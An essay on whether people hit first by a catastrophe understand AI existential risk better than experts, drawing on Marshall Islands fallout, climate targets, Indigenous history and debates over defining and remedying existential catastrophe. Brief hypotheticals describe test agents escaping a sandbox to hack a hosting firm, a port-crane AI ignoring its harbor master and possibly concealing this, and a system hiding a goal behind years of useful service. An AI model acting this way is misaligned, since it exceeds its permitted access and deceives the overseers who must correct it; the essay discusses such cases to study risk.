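Staff at AI companies are in the best position to see many of the causes of a catastrophe. They work with models months before the public does, they can read training records, and they know which tests managers skipped to meet a deadline. But no single employee sees everything, because, as Fazelpour and Fleisher note, separate teams, and sometimes separate organizations, do different parts of the work of building an AI system. The people who collect ratings may never learn how the finished system behaves.

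Outsiders may also notice a danger first. Suppose an AI company is testing how well its agents, systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, can find security flaws. The test is supposed to keep the agents off the internet, but some get out and break into the servers of a firm that hosts other people's software. The firm's security staff notice the break-in the next morning and announce it. The AI company has records of everything its agents did, but nobody there has looked at them yet, and an engineer realizes where the attack came from only some days later.

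The AI company runs the agents, so it is better placed than anyone else to find out what they are doing. Yet the first sign of trouble comes from their target, a hosting firm. The company can have evidence without noticing it, and a victim usually has good reason to notice. Explaining the attack still requires the company's records, because the hosting firm can see what happened to its own servers but not how the agents got out of the test or what they were trying to do.

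The hosting firm is in a better position to notice because the attack hit it, not because it is marginalized. It is a technology company with security staff. If the agents had broken into a village clinic instead, the nurse there might have noticed only that the computer was slow. She would also have had first-hand evidence, but not the training to recognize it or, if she had recognized it, anyone to listen to her. Someone's position can give them evidence, but money and skills affect what they can do with it, and marginalized people often have the evidence without the money or skills.

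Even if the final catastrophe would strike everybody at once, smaller failures may come first and hit particular companies, towns and workers. The people affected will have evidence that others lack, whether or not anyone asks them for it.

### Five questions about the same danger

Of the proposed sources of better insight, only the experience of suffering a harm and part of the motive to understand it require unequal exposure to the danger. The others come from work, dependence on more powerful people, or what a group has done together. So whether equal exposure would remove epistemic privilege depends on which question about the danger someone is asking.

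Whether AI systems will escape control depends partly on the technology and partly on how companies behave, and people inside the companies have most of the evidence on both. Poor or excluded people have an advantage here only if their work gives them one, as the annotator's does. Living in an exposed place, however, can help someone judge who would be struck first. A resident of a flood-prone district knows which roads go under and which neighbors have no car, and similar knowledge would matter in any catastrophe that came in stages. If everyone were struck at the same moment, there would be no such differences to know about.

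What counts as a catastrophe depends more on concepts and values than on evidence. Nearly everyone would count extinction, but people might disagree about a comfortable world in which no human had any influence. A person who has lived well under a government that ignored her may have a clearer idea of what is wrong with that world, or may find it tolerable. Her experience is no less relevant if everyone is equally exposed to the risk.

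Nobody has experienced the catastrophe itself, and no group has a record of forecasting it correctly, but someone who knows more about the causes could still estimate its likelihood better. What should be done depends partly on the answers to the other questions and partly on how a measure would work in practice. For example, a clerk who has to approve 400 decisions a day knows that she won't be reading them, a problem that policymakers in Brussels may miss when they require human approval for every important decision.

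| Question | What could give someone better insight | Would equal exposure remove the privilege? |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI systems escape control? | Access to the systems, to their training and to decisions about them | No |
| Who would be struck first? | Knowing what people in a particular place depend on | Yes, because nobody would be first |
| What counts as a catastrophe? | Having lived without influence or security, and having words for what was missing | No, though for extinction there is little left to dispute |
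| How likely is it? | Knowing the causes, and forecasting well on similar matters | Only an advantage that came from having suffered the harm |
| What should be done? | Knowing how a measure would work where one lives or works | No |

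## What those hit first knew about earlier dangers

Nobody can yet check whether the first people struck by an AI catastrophe would understand it better than the experts, but we can examine older dangers. Writers have described both nuclear weapons and climate change as threats to all humanity, and both harmed some people long before they could harm everyone.

### Fallout on Rongelap

On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb, code-named Bravo, at Bikini in the Marshall Islands, which it governed on behalf of the United Nations. The National Security Archive's *60th Anniversary of Castle BRAVO Nuclear Test* (2014), a set of declassified documents with commentary, puts the explosion at 15 megatons; planners had expected 6. Radioactive ash fell on Rongelap, an atoll about 180 kilometers away. Children played with it as if it were snow, and families drank water from tanks it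 had fallen into. Most of the islanders had been sick by the time the Americans evacuated them, more than two days later.

So exposure had not taught them what the ash was. The people who did know about fallout worked for the testing program. In 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff wrote that fallout from a bomb could kill some survivors within hours and others only after years. By April 1948 the military had concluded that most of the Marshall Islands failed its own weather criteria for a test site. Hours before Bravo, forecasters saw some winds heading for Rongelap but thought them too slow to matter, and the commanders went ahead. *The Legacy of U.S. Nuclear Testing in the Marshall Islands* (Makhijani, 2025) takes these details from official records and histories, though Greenpeace Germany, which campaigns against nuclear weapons, paid for the review.

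The islanders were less confident than the authorities that the sick would recover completely. A group of 111 Marshallese petitioned the United Nations on 20 April to stop the tests. They wrote in their *Petition from the Marshallese People* (1954), which the United States Mission to the United Nations forwarded to Washington, that no one could promise a complete recovery with any certainty. Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, had already told reporters that the evacuated islanders seemed "well and happy", according to Common Dreams' *Atomic Atolls* (2010). His commission helped draft the Department of State telegram *Marshallese Petition* (1954), which gave the official reply that there was "no medical reason" to expect permanent effects on the islanders' general health.

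Over the following decades, American doctors found many thyroid tumors and a fatal leukemia among the evacuees. The petitioners had been right, although they knew less about radiation than the officials did. They had also claimed less, and they had no testing program to defend.

The eleven members of the Marshallese Congress committee who signed first included a judge, several teachers, a medical practitioner and some businessmen, and none of them gave Rongelap as a home atoll. They connected what happened on Rongelap with what had happened on Bikini and Enewetak, where the United States had moved people off their land to make room for the tests, and they asked "Where next?" Their insight came more from organized reflection than from direct exposure, so it is a fairly good example of a standpoint.

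A second disagreement concerned whether Rongelap was safe to live on. The commission sent the islanders home in 1957, after calculations that dealt inadequately with contaminated food. The islanders complained for years about sickness and bad fish. In 1985 they left on their own, while an American ambassador claimed that Rongelap received less radiation than Denver, according to Firth. In 2007 a tribunal set up to hear Marshallese claims found that the American doctors had known in 1957 that the islands were highly contaminated but had not told the residents, as Newsday reported. Here the islanders did learn something from living with the danger, because the calculations had gone wrong on the food they ate every day.

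### What the mothers could and couldn't know

A third disagreement is still open. Women throughout the islands reported stillbirths and babies with severe malformations. The anthropologist Glenn Alcalay asked women from ten atoll communities about all their pregnancies. On Rongelap, women averaged 0.07 miscarriages and stillbirths each before 1951 and 1.05 from 1952, when the hydrogen bomb tests began. On Jaluit, 830 kilometers from Bikini, the average rose from 0.07 to 0.52.

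The rise proves little by itself. Many of these women presumably had most of their childbearing years after 1951, and people forget early miscarriages. The difference between the near atoll and the far one is harder to dismiss, though women who had heard more about fallout may have searched their memories harder. Makhijani thinks the link is plausible, since radioactive iodine and tritium can cross the placenta, but he says nobody can settle it without a systematic study. Researchers have studied thyroid disease more. Takahashi, Schoemaker and colleagues (2007), in *The Relationship of Thyroid Cancer with Radiation Exposure from Nuclear Weapon Testing*, screened 3,709 people, 60 percent of the surviving Marshallese born before Bravo.

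Several witnesses described births that looked like a bunch of grapes. That is a good description of a molar pregnancy, in which the placenta grows into a mass of cysts. Molar pregnancies also happen in places that fallout never reached. The women knew better than any doctor how often these births were happening on their atolls, but they could not tell by sight whether a bomb was the cause.

The American doctors could have used what the women knew. In 1997 some of the doctors published a review of the medical effects of Bravo that covered 252 people, less than 2 percent of the population. They attributed much of the islanders' unrest to unhappiness about losing their homes and a failure to understand radiation. Official scientists later came closer to the islanders' view of how far the fallout had spread. In 2004 the National Cancer Institute estimated that the tests would cause 500 extra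 cancers, 13 percent of them in the southern atolls. A government-sponsored estimate in 2010 lowered the total to 170.

The petition had little immediate effect. The Soviet Union proposed that the United States stop testing in the islands, and India proposed that it wait for the International Court of Justice to rule on whether the tests were legal (Hansard, 1954). The American ambassador, Lodge (1954), reported that the UN's Trusteeship Council had instead adopted, by nine votes to three, a resolution the United States supported. The islanders petitioned again in 1956, and the tests went on until 1958.

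The National Security Archive credits outrage over the Bravo test with helping to bring about the partial test ban of 1963, but much of that outrage was about the crew of a Japanese fishing boat that the ash also hit. In 1995 Lijon Eknilang, who was eight when the ash fell on Rongelap, told the International Court of Justice about her miscarriages. The court advised a year later that using nuclear weapons would generally be unlawful, though it left open the case of a state fighting for its survival. She could tell the judges what fallout had done to her and her neighbors, but not how likely a nuclear war was.

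### Half a degree

In December 2009 governments met in Copenhagen to agree on a limit to global warming. Most rich countries wanted 2 °C above pre-industrial temperatures. The BBC's *What does 1.5C mean in a warming world?* traces that figure to the economist William Nordhaus in 1975, and says European ministers were endorsing it by the mid-1990s. The Conversation notes that there had been no full scientific assessment of what was safe.

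The Alliance of Small Island States, a group of 44 countries, wanted to limit global warming to 1.5 °C. Grenada's prime minister, Tillman Thomas, speaking for the alliance, asked for "well below" that, according to Common Dreams (2015). Climate Home News' *A brief history of the 1.5C target* quotes President Mohamed Nasheed of the Maldives asking the larger countries, "How can you ask my country to go extinct?" The agreement they reached kept the 2 °C limit and promised only to consider the lower one.

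The islanders knew things about their own countries that most negotiators didn't, such as how high the land was and where the drinking water came from. But nobody had lived in a world 1.5 °C warmer, let alone 2 °C, and islanders who saw the tide in their gardens couldn't tell from it how much higher it would come with another half degree. Another article in The Conversation explains that for this the vulnerable countries relied on projections from the IPCC, the United Nations' panel of climate scientists, as well as on what they were already seeing.

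Governments agreed in 2010 to review the limit, and scientists and delegates then held a series of meetings. Climate Analytics (2018), a research institute that has advised island states, says the alliance took an active part. By the middle of the 2015 Paris conference, about 114 governments had backed 1.5 °C, and the treaty committed its parties to stay well below 2 °C and to try for 1.5 °C. The governments then asked the IPCC to examine the lower figure.

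In *Global Warming of 1.5 °C* (2018), the IPCC projected that coral reefs would decline by a further 70 to 90 percent at 1.5 °C and by more than 99 percent at 2 °C. It also projected that sea level in 2100 would be about 10 centimeters lower at 1.5 °C than at 2 °C, exposing up to 10 million fewer people to the related risks.

The comparison showed that 2 °C would be much worse than 1.5 °C for the things low islands depend on, as their governments had claimed. It also showed that 1.5 °C was less safe than people had hoped. Scientific American's *Has the Original U.N. Climate Goal Been Forgotten?* reported that, according to the 2015 review, up to half of the reefs might survive at 1.5 °C. Three years later, the IPCC projected that only 10 to 30 percent would. The island states were right that 2 °C was too much, but may have been too optimistic about their own limit of 1.5 °C.

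Their exposure gave them a reason to ask about a limit that scientists had studied very little, and their alliance gave them enough influence to get the question examined, though the answer came from ordinary expertise. Some of the disagreement was about how much loss was tolerable, which an official in Berlin and one in the Maldives could dispute even if they accepted the same projections.

Having a lot to lose from missing a target also doesn't help anyone judge whether the world can meet it. The sociologist Béatrice Cointe, quoted in Prothom Alo's *Dreaming the impossible dream*, calls 1.5 °C "an almost impossible target". The first year more than 1.5 °C warmer than the pre-industrial average was 2024, though the limit applies to longer-term averages.

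### Worlds that have already ended

Nobody has lived through human extinction, but Kyle Whyte, a philosopher and member of the Citizen Potawatomi Nation, thinks some people have experienced something close to it. In the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi to move from the Great Lakes region to the Great Plains. In *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* (2019), Whyte points out that his ancestors had to adjust very quickly to a different climate and ecosystem. Knowing when the ice on a northern lake would bear a person's weight, for example, would have been useless in Kansas.

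President Andrew Jackson told Congress in 1830 that removing Indigenous peoples was a "benevolent policy". The Potawatomi knew without being told that he was wrong. In 1838 militiamen marched about 850 of them from Indiana to Kansas, and around 40 died on the way, most of them children. Hardly any historian would now defend Jackson's description, though no panel of experts settled the disagreement.

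In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, Whyte argues that some Indigenous people already see the present as a dystopia, so they don't share the usual dread of climate change as a coming disaster. e-flux's *Look Above, the Sky is Falling* criticizes the assumption that "our apocalypse must be universal". It repeats an estimate that 95 percent of the Indigenous people of the Americas, more than 50 million, died between 1492 and 1610. The figures are uncertain, but historians agree that the losses were enormous and that epidemics caused many of them.

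In *Is There Any World to Come?* (2015), the Brazilian philosopher Déborah Danowski and the anthropologist Eduardo Viveiros de Castro say that people picture the end of the world as a separation between a world and its inhabitants, in which one of the two disappears. Extinction removes the inhabitants, whereas the Potawatomi who reached Kansas were still alive but had lost the world they knew. Danowski and Viveiros de Castro also call the end of the world a "fractal" event, meaning roughly that it can happen at different scales, to one people while others carry on.

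On this view, others can learn from people who lived on after an earlier catastrophe. Whyte (2016), in *Our Ancestors' Dystopia Now*, describes Indigenous conservationists who focus on particular plants and animals their communities have lived with for generations. A people that has lost one homeland has practical reasons to know which relationships it can't do without.

This is convincing about catastrophes that people survive, but less informative about extinction. *Is There Any World to Come?* begins with a drawing of two masked Jurupixuna, made on an expedition for the Portuguese crown in the late eighteenth century. The caption calls the Jurupixuna extinct, and if that is correct, none are left to describe what their end was like.

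Nobody now alive made the march of 1838 either, so Whyte's knowledge of it comes from a community's memory and long reflection on it. A historian can learn the route, the number of deaths and perhaps much more from the records, though Vanello would probably say that the historian could not learn everything.

### A gas in the basement

Examples like these tend to favor the people hit first, because we remember the witnesses who turned out to be right. Household radon doesn't threaten humanity, but it is a useful check because it shows how little people may learn from living with a hazard.

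Radon is a radioactive gas that comes from uranium in the ground and seeps into houses through cracks in the floor. Like the radioactivity Beck wrote about, it has no smell. In December 1984 an engineer named Stanley Watras kept setting off the radiation alarms at the Pennsylvania nuclear power station where he worked. Investigators traced the radioactivity to his own house, where radon was more than 600 times the level at which the US Environmental Protection Agency now advises action. Nothing in the house had warned his family, and the first warning came from alarms installed for another purpose. Officials had not expected it either, because they had been worrying mainly about houses built on uranium waste.

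Even a careful resident would learn little from experience. In 2005 Sarah Darby and colleagues pooled 13 European studies of radon and lung cancer. Their results imply that of 1,000 lifelong non-smokers in houses without radon, about 4 would get lung cancer by age 75, compared with about 7 in houses with ten times the world's average level. No family could notice so small a difference. Nearly everyone in the high-radon houses would stay free of the disease and might reasonably conclude that their house was safe.

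The miners of Schneeberg in Saxony breathed high levels of radon, and lung disease killed so many of them that they knew for centuries the work was deadly. They did not know why until scientists found the cause. Experience is therefore more likely to reveal a danger when the harm is common and easy to see, as it was at Schneeberg and on Rongelap.

It can also point to the wrong cause. Some people believe that mobile phone signals make them ill. A 2010 review by James Rubin and colleagues covered 46 experiments in which neither the volunteers nor the testers knew whether a signal was on. It found no good evidence that the volunteers could detect the signal or that it caused their symptoms. The symptoms were real, and a doctor should take them seriously, but the volunteers were apparently mistaken about their cause.

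### How far the cases carry over to AI

We can learn little about sudden extinction from any of these cases, because it would leave no survivors and no further harm to prevent. Bravo left survivors, and a warning could still prevent harm because the United States exploded five more bombs in the islands within eleven weeks.

A loss of control that came in stages would be different. Suppose an AI system that runs the cranes in a port starts to ignore the harbor master. The company switches it off for a day, finds a fault and announces that there is no reason to expect more trouble. The dockers know that it has done similar but smaller things for two years, always at night, but the company investigates only the day that got into the newspapers. Like the Marshallese women, the dockers know better than the experts how often something has gone wrong. They don't know whether the cause is a bad sensor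 or a system that is hiding what it does, but the company would be foolish to dismiss what they have seen because they can't explain it.

The fallout case applies best to failures like these, where people can see the damage and the experts have a reason to play it down. It applies less well when the harm is invisible. A system that pursued a hidden goal might be pleasant and useful for years. Its users, like the families in the radon houses, would grow more confident with each year of good service, and they would have no test as reliable as a radon detector.

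The climate case is relevant to deciding how much risk to accept. Suppose governments let AI systems run power grids as long as they cause a blackout of more than a day no more than once in ten years. A country whose hospitals have plenty of generator fuel might agree. Doctors in a country where the fuel lasts six hours would know why their country should refuse, while other people might never have asked about the fuel. But in the climate case, the island states could ask scientists to compare two temperatures on a scale that everybody accepted. Loss of control has no such scale, so a group of worried countries that wanted a stricter limit would find it much harder to get an answer.

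Indigenous accounts are most relevant to a future in which people survive but have lost their influence, a scenario for which Kulveit and colleagues use Indigenous peoples as an example. These accounts can describe life under institutions that someone else designed, and which losses turned out to matter most. They are weaker evidence about whether AI systems would take control in the first place. The settlers who took Potawatomi land wanted it for familiar reasons, while a misaligned AI system might have quite different goals, or might fail without trying to take anything.

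If people lost control of AI in stages, a warning would help only while somebody could still act on it. The United States kept testing nuclear weapons for four years after the first Marshallese petition, although it could have stopped at any time. If an AI system had already escaped, the people in charge might listen to a warning and be unable to do anything about it. The most useful warnings would then come from small, early failures, when the people affected would have the least reason to think they were seeing the start of something larger.

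## How the problem is posed, and which remedies follow

Whether people treat a small failure as a warning depends on what they are looking for. An engineer who works on preventing human extinction may not record that an AI-run port crane failed to follow the harbor master's instructions one night, while a dockers' union that wants fewer accidents will. The engineer would probably suggest more research on how AI systems form goals, and the union would probably suggest a rule that lets any docker stop the crane. Even people who fear the same catastrophe have to decide, from their own standpoint, what to call it and what the name covers.

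### Potential and technological maturity

Bostrom's definition, the best known, counts a permanent loss of potential along with extinction. In 2013 he listed four ways an existential catastrophe could happen. Humanity could die out before it reached "technological maturity", permanently stop short of it, reach it in an irredeemably flawed way, or reach it and then come to ruin. Technological maturity means roughly the highest possible level of economic productivity and control over nature.

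Suppose five billion people live in peace in the year 2300, with today's medicine and machines and no poverty, and their descendants live the same way for a million years. Bostrom classifies this as an existential catastrophe because technology leveled off, though many people would be glad for their grandchildren to have such a future.

Cremer and Kemp (2021) center their criticism on this in *Democratising Risk*. Carla Zoe Cremer worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed, and Luke Kemp at a similar center in Cambridge. They trace the definition to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines three beliefs. Transhumanists think it would be good for people to become or create beings with longer and richer lives than ours. Total utilitarians want as much well-being in the universe as possible, whoever has it. Strong longtermists hold that in some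 situations we ought to choose whatever is best for the very long run. Together, these beliefs give the future enormous moral weight. Bostrom estimates that our descendants could run 10³⁸ simulated minds per century in our part of the universe, or about 10²⁸ for each person now alive.

Few people seem to hold all three beliefs. Cremer and Kemp cite a survey in which less than a quarter of philosophers favored consequentialism, the family of views that includes utilitarianism, and a 2007 survey of 760 members of a transhumanist association, 90 percent of them men. The second survey is weak evidence because it covers only people who joined an association, and Cremer and Kemp admit that nobody knows how many other people would accept transhumanist ideas. They also concede that an unrepresentative view can be right, but they object to a whole field relying on one, especially a field that advises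 governments.

Their charge that the definition treats nuclear extinction and a billion sustainable years without new technology as equally bad goes a little too far. Two events can belong to the same category without being equally bad, just as a sprain and a broken neck are both injuries. But the charge is fair against a total utilitarian who accepts Bostrom's numbers, because five billion contented people are almost nothing compared with 10³⁸ minds a century.

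The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord tries to avoid taking sides by speaking only of humanity's long-term potential, without defining it. He proposes that we first make the world safe and then hold a "Long Reflection" on what to do with it. Cremer and Kemp reply that we can't know when humanity's potential is safe until we have some idea of what it is. They allow for a partial answer, since almost everyone wants to avoid extinction or a nuclear winter, whatever else they want.

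Joshua Schuster and Derek Woods object to what the definition leaves out. In *Endgame Philosophy* they point out that genocide doesn't count, because it destroys a people and not the species, and that Bostrom called even the worst historical disasters "mere ripples" from the viewpoint of humanity as a whole. In 2013 he complained that a research database held 900 papers on dung beetles and fewer than 50 on human extinction. Schuster and Woods repeated the search in 2020 and also searched for "genocide", finding 7,166 papers. They see no sign that Bostrom or his colleagues had used the Indigenous writing on surviving genocide, such as Whyte's. According to The Good Robot, a podcast on which they appeared, their remedy is more cooperation and wider participation in social and ecological questions.

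Bostrom had answered part of this in advance. In *Existential Risks* (2002) he wrote that calling a catastrophe endurable does not make it acceptable, and that a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years could be terminal for the groups it persecuted. It is reasonable for him to have a term for dangers to the whole species. Schuster and Woods are less convincing when they argue that every genocide also threatens the species, since most people outside the targeted group have usually survived. But their complaint about neglected knowledge still holds, because nothing in Bostrom's definition stops a researcher who studies extinction from learning how peoples have lived through the destruction of their societies.

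### Whether any definition could be neutral

Anyone who wants to prevent existential catastrophes has to say what they are, and the philosopher Hilary Greaves shows how hard it is to do this without a moral judgment. In *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (2023), she starts with the simplest definition, the extinction of the human species. She amends this to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that began on Earth, because humanity will die out eventually whatever we do, and it would be no disaster if our descendants evolved into another species just as intelligent and capable of happiness.

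Even this is too narrow for her purpose, because it leaves out permanent tyranny and collapse without recovery. She therefore prefers to count any event about as bad as extinction, measured by the loss of expected value, meaning the value of each possible future weighted by its probability.

She illustrates this with a dictatorship that takes over the world and has only a 1 percent chance of ever falling. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a free future is worth 100 and a future under the dictatorship is worth 2. After the takeover, the best possible future is still worth 100, so in one sense humanity has lost no potential. But the expected value is now 0.01 × 100 + 0.99 × 2, or 2.98. If it was close to 100 before, it has fallen by about 97 percent.

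The 100 and the 2 are moral judgments, and another person might write 100 and 40. Greaves accepts this, and she finds no definition in the literature that avoids such judgments, apart from those in terms of extinction. Even "premature" arguably contains one, because it implies a view about how long humanity ought to last.

Other writers have responded by narrowing the term or tolerating several meanings. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) proposes using it mainly for extinction, partly because people on both sides of the AI debate slide between very different harms. Kasirzadeh deliberately refers to "humanity" where Bostrom refers to all intelligent life from Earth. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes outcomes by survival, what civilization can still do, and how much say people still have, but still defines existential risk in general with the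 old wording about lost potential. An insider's post, *Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions*, complains that assumptions that began as rules of thumb have become fixed in the field's vocabulary.

After a workshop in May 2023, 18 researchers declared that they could work together without agreeing on a definition of existential risk. Their *Statement on Pluralism in Existential Risk Studies* (Futerman and colleagues, 2023) accepts several meanings, including a risk to the existence of a particular community or "world". They admit that pluralism would require the field's most influential people to give up some power. Commenters on the Effective Altruism Forum asked which perspectives were missing, which is a reasonable question for anyone who recommends diversity. One suspected that the signatories had left-wing perspectives in mind and would not welcome many more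 Trump supporters.

The definition of existential catastrophe can rule out remedies. If stopping short of technological maturity is an existential catastrophe, a permanent ban on advanced AI would be one too, and even a long delay begins to look dangerous. Cremer and Kemp noted in 2021 that Ord ranked AI as the century's greatest existential risk but recommended research on making it safe rather than slowing its development. The same field was willing to stop dangerous experiments on viruses. Cremer and Kemp suspected that the difference lay in what the field's members wanted, since AI is central to the techno-utopian future and modified viruses aren't.

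In 2021 it was reasonable to suspect that a transhumanist outlook dictates which remedies people favor, but it doesn't. Yudkowsky has long called himself a transhumanist, and he now campaigns for an international ban on superintelligence because he thinks building it hastily would destroy the future transhumanists hope for.

### The language of the nuclear strategists

Cohn's study of people who planned for nuclear war is the classic account of how a profession's vocabulary affects its thinking. She spent two weeks at a summer program listening to men discuss nuclear war without emotion. She wondered how they could think that way, and stayed on at the university's defense technology center to find out.

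Cohn (1987), in *Sex and Death in the Rational World of Defense Intellectuals*, described defense strategists as speaking a dialect full of soothing terms. A "clean bomb" released relatively little radioactivity, and dead civilians were "collateral damage". If she asked a question in ordinary English, the strategists treated her as ignorant or naive. When she learned the dialect, they took her seriously, but she could no longer say what had worried her. The dialect had no word for peace, and the nearest term, "strategic stability", meant a balance between arsenals. She also found her own assumptions changing, and later described the language as affecting what people can think as well as what they can say. Larkin (2025), in *The Rational World of Defense Intellectuals—Revisited*, reads the paper as showing how experts could put off facing the deadly consequences of their plans.

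Cohn was one observer at one center, and she had no comparison group. Surgeons also have a calm private language, and most patients would prefer a calm surgeon. Her study doesn't show that the strategists were wrong about deterrence, but her experience helps to separate the influence of social background from that of a profession. Her gender and class didn't change during her stay, but her thinking did, so the influence came from joining the profession. If AI safety works the same way, the field could recruit from every continent and its recruits could still think alike after a year.

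There is already some evidence of such a language. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) point out in *Views on AI aren't binary* that "misalignment" can be a euphemism when somebody is denied a job or a loan because a program is biased. A woman whose mortgage application is rejected because of where she lives, for example, would probably not call the bank's software misaligned.

### Crawford's apex predator

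In 2016 Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. She called worry about superintelligence a distraction from the discrimination that engineers were already building into software. She wrote that the loudest voices belonged to affluent white men, for whom the biggest threat was perhaps "an artificially intelligent apex predator", and that the threats were already here for people who faced marginalization or bias.

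The remark could be true even if the affluent white men made no mistake, though people often take it as an accusation of bias. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance that AI will kill everyone in the next 30 years. A rich man of 30 might have a 4 percent chance of dying from anything else in that time, so AI would endanger him more than everything else combined. A miner of the same age might have a 25 percent chance of dying from other causes, five times the danger from AI. They could agree on every figure and still disagree on what to worry about first.

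The example supports Crawford's explanation of priorities, but not the claim that the rich man's worry is mistaken, since removing the danger would save the miner from the same 5 percent risk. Whether society should work on this danger first also depends on the cost and on whether work on one danger takes anything away from work on the other.

Crawford's critics have concentrated on that last point. Robert Hart, in Undark's *When Artificial Intelligence Gets Too Clever by Half* (2017), granted that distraction was a legitimate worry but said that nobody had offered evidence for it. He thought the opposite more likely and gave the example of a new Cambridge center for the study of AI, which began with $13 million that the university's existential risk center had largely secured. This is only one case, and it doesn't show whether the money, which went to Cambridge academics, helped anyone whom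 a biased program had treated unfairly.

Crawford later put her objection in terms of power. *How AI Fails Us* (Siddarth, Acemoglu and colleagues, 2021), of which she was one of seven coauthors, argues that pursuing autonomous machines that outperform people concentrates decisions in an engineering elite. It favors systems that help people work together. A more sweeping version in Flux (2023) recommended learning about AI's existential threat from the marginalized people AI has already harmed. That is good advice about harms like those they have suffered, such as an unjust decision nobody can reverse, but it assumes that the existential threat is of the same kind, which is the point in dispute.

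Bristow and colleagues collected what each camp says about the other, while warning that the camps are stereotypes. They report the charge that Torres makes about elites, and the reply that working only on present harms is like rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic. They think the camps disagree mainly about how likely uncontrollable AI is, and that differences in background may explain some of the camps' priorities.

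Not all critics of the focus on extinction speak for the marginalized. *Examining Popular Arguments* mentions Aidan Gomez, who runs Cohere, a company that sells AI to businesses, and who criticized the attention to existential risk at the first international AI summit. Talk of extinction is presumably bad for his business, so one could explain his view by his position as easily as Crawford explained the views of the men she wrote about by theirs.

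### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Governments also pose the problem, and because they do it in public declarations, their choices are easy to compare.

| Summit | Hosts | Stated aim | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Britain | A shared understanding of the risks from the most advanced models | 28 countries and the EU warned of possible "catastrophic" harm; Britain set up a safety institute |
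| AI Seoul Summit, May 2024 | South Korea and Britain | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks and define unacceptable risks |
| AI Action Summit, Paris, February 2025 | France and India | AI in the public interest, work, innovation, trust and global governance | About 60 countries signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI; the United States and Britain refused |
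| AI Impact Summit, New Delhi, February 2026 | India | "People, Planet, Progress" | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration on spreading AI's benefits, with voluntary commitments |

One session at Bletchley Park dealt with losing control of advanced AI. In New Delhi, one of seven working groups covered safety and trust, while others covered topics such as skills, science and access to computing power. This looks like good evidence that the description of the problem depends on who convenes the meeting. India has many people who could use AI but few of the companies that build the most advanced systems, so its government understandably asked how to get more of the benefits.

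But other things changed besides the hosts. By 2025 AI had become a large industry and governments were competing for investment. France is a rich country, and its president announced €109 billion of planned AI spending there at the Paris summit. The United States signed the declaration at Bletchley Park, refused the one in Paris, and endorsed the one in New Delhi. It had a new government by the Paris summit, though its place in the world was much the same throughout. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris audience that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. Britain also refused to sign in Paris, partly because it thought the statement included too little about national security.

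India, Kenya and Nigeria had all signed the warning of catastrophic harm in 2023. Their delegates may have believed it and still preferred a summit about something else. The declarations are better evidence of which subjects a host wants to discuss than of what the participating governments believe, and they don't show whether the Bletchley Park or New Delhi summit had the better agenda.

### Five remedies and their supporters

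Alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has wealthy supporters. AI companies employ many of the researchers, and many independent researchers depend on a few donors with ties to effective altruism. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, the best known of these donors, Coefficient Giving, has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups concerned with the arrival of transformative AI. The article discloses that Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

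Alignment research costs the companies salaries and computing time, but they can keep building AI systems. They can also control what their researchers publish. A former OpenAI employee told the publication Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched drafts for anything unflattering, and that researchers avoided projects they didn't expect to get approved. The companies' position therefore makes the field's knowledge worse, even if nobody lies. The research is still worth doing, because if companies are going to build these systems, somebody has to learn how to control them.

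An agreed slowdown has support both inside and outside AI companies. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a letter asking AI labs for a pause of at least six months, and more than 30,000 people signed it. In July 2026 staff at AI labs backed a slowdown in a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Many people in such jobs own shares whose value depends on fast growth, so signing could cost them money. Courts give more weight to testimony that hurts the witness's own interests, and it seems right to do the same here.

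Still, leading companies would lose less from an agreed slowdown than from slowing down alone. Suppose one company is a year ahead, and every company agrees to take two years over its next model instead of one. The leader stays ahead, and a firm in Brazil that hoped to catch up is still behind. Sick people would also wait longer for new treatments, the harm Bostrom emphasizes in his timing model.

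In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares call for a worldwide halt to advanced AI development, with international monitoring of anyone who owns more than about eight of the most advanced AI chips of 2024. They would have other countries destroy a secret data center, by air strike if necessary, if the country that built it ignored all warnings. Their institute is funded by donations and sells no AI, so a ban would cost it no revenue, while chip makers and AI companies would lose a great deal. Countries without nuclear weapons would have more reason to fear the air strikes than countries with them. India has refused for decades to join the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considers discriminatory because five countries are allowed to keep their bombs. It might well say the same of a chip treaty drafted by Washington and Beijing.

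Different sorts of people support a ban, however. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support for it and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe. The signatories included the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, Donald Trump's former chief strategist Steve Bannon, and Prince Harry. Their agreement would be hard to explain by a shared social position.

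The two stereotyped camps agree most on national regulation. Bristow and colleagues note that both support many of the same proposals. In September 2025 California passed a law, SB 53, that requires the largest AI developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Anthropic, one of those developers, supported it. The law can't have cost the company much, because it already published a safety plan, and the maximum fine is $1 million per violation for firms with revenue above $500 million, or at most 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. The law can protect people outside California, but only a government with power over the developer can enforce such a law. If Ghana passed the same one, a developer in San Francisco could ignore it or stop serving Ghana.

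For that reason, people in countries without large AI companies often care more about access to models. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the American government also encouraged developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, so this remedy has powerful supporters too. Developers who release these models give up some sales and can't take them back. But the official in Accra, whose ministry depended on American software, could run her own copy that no company could switch off.

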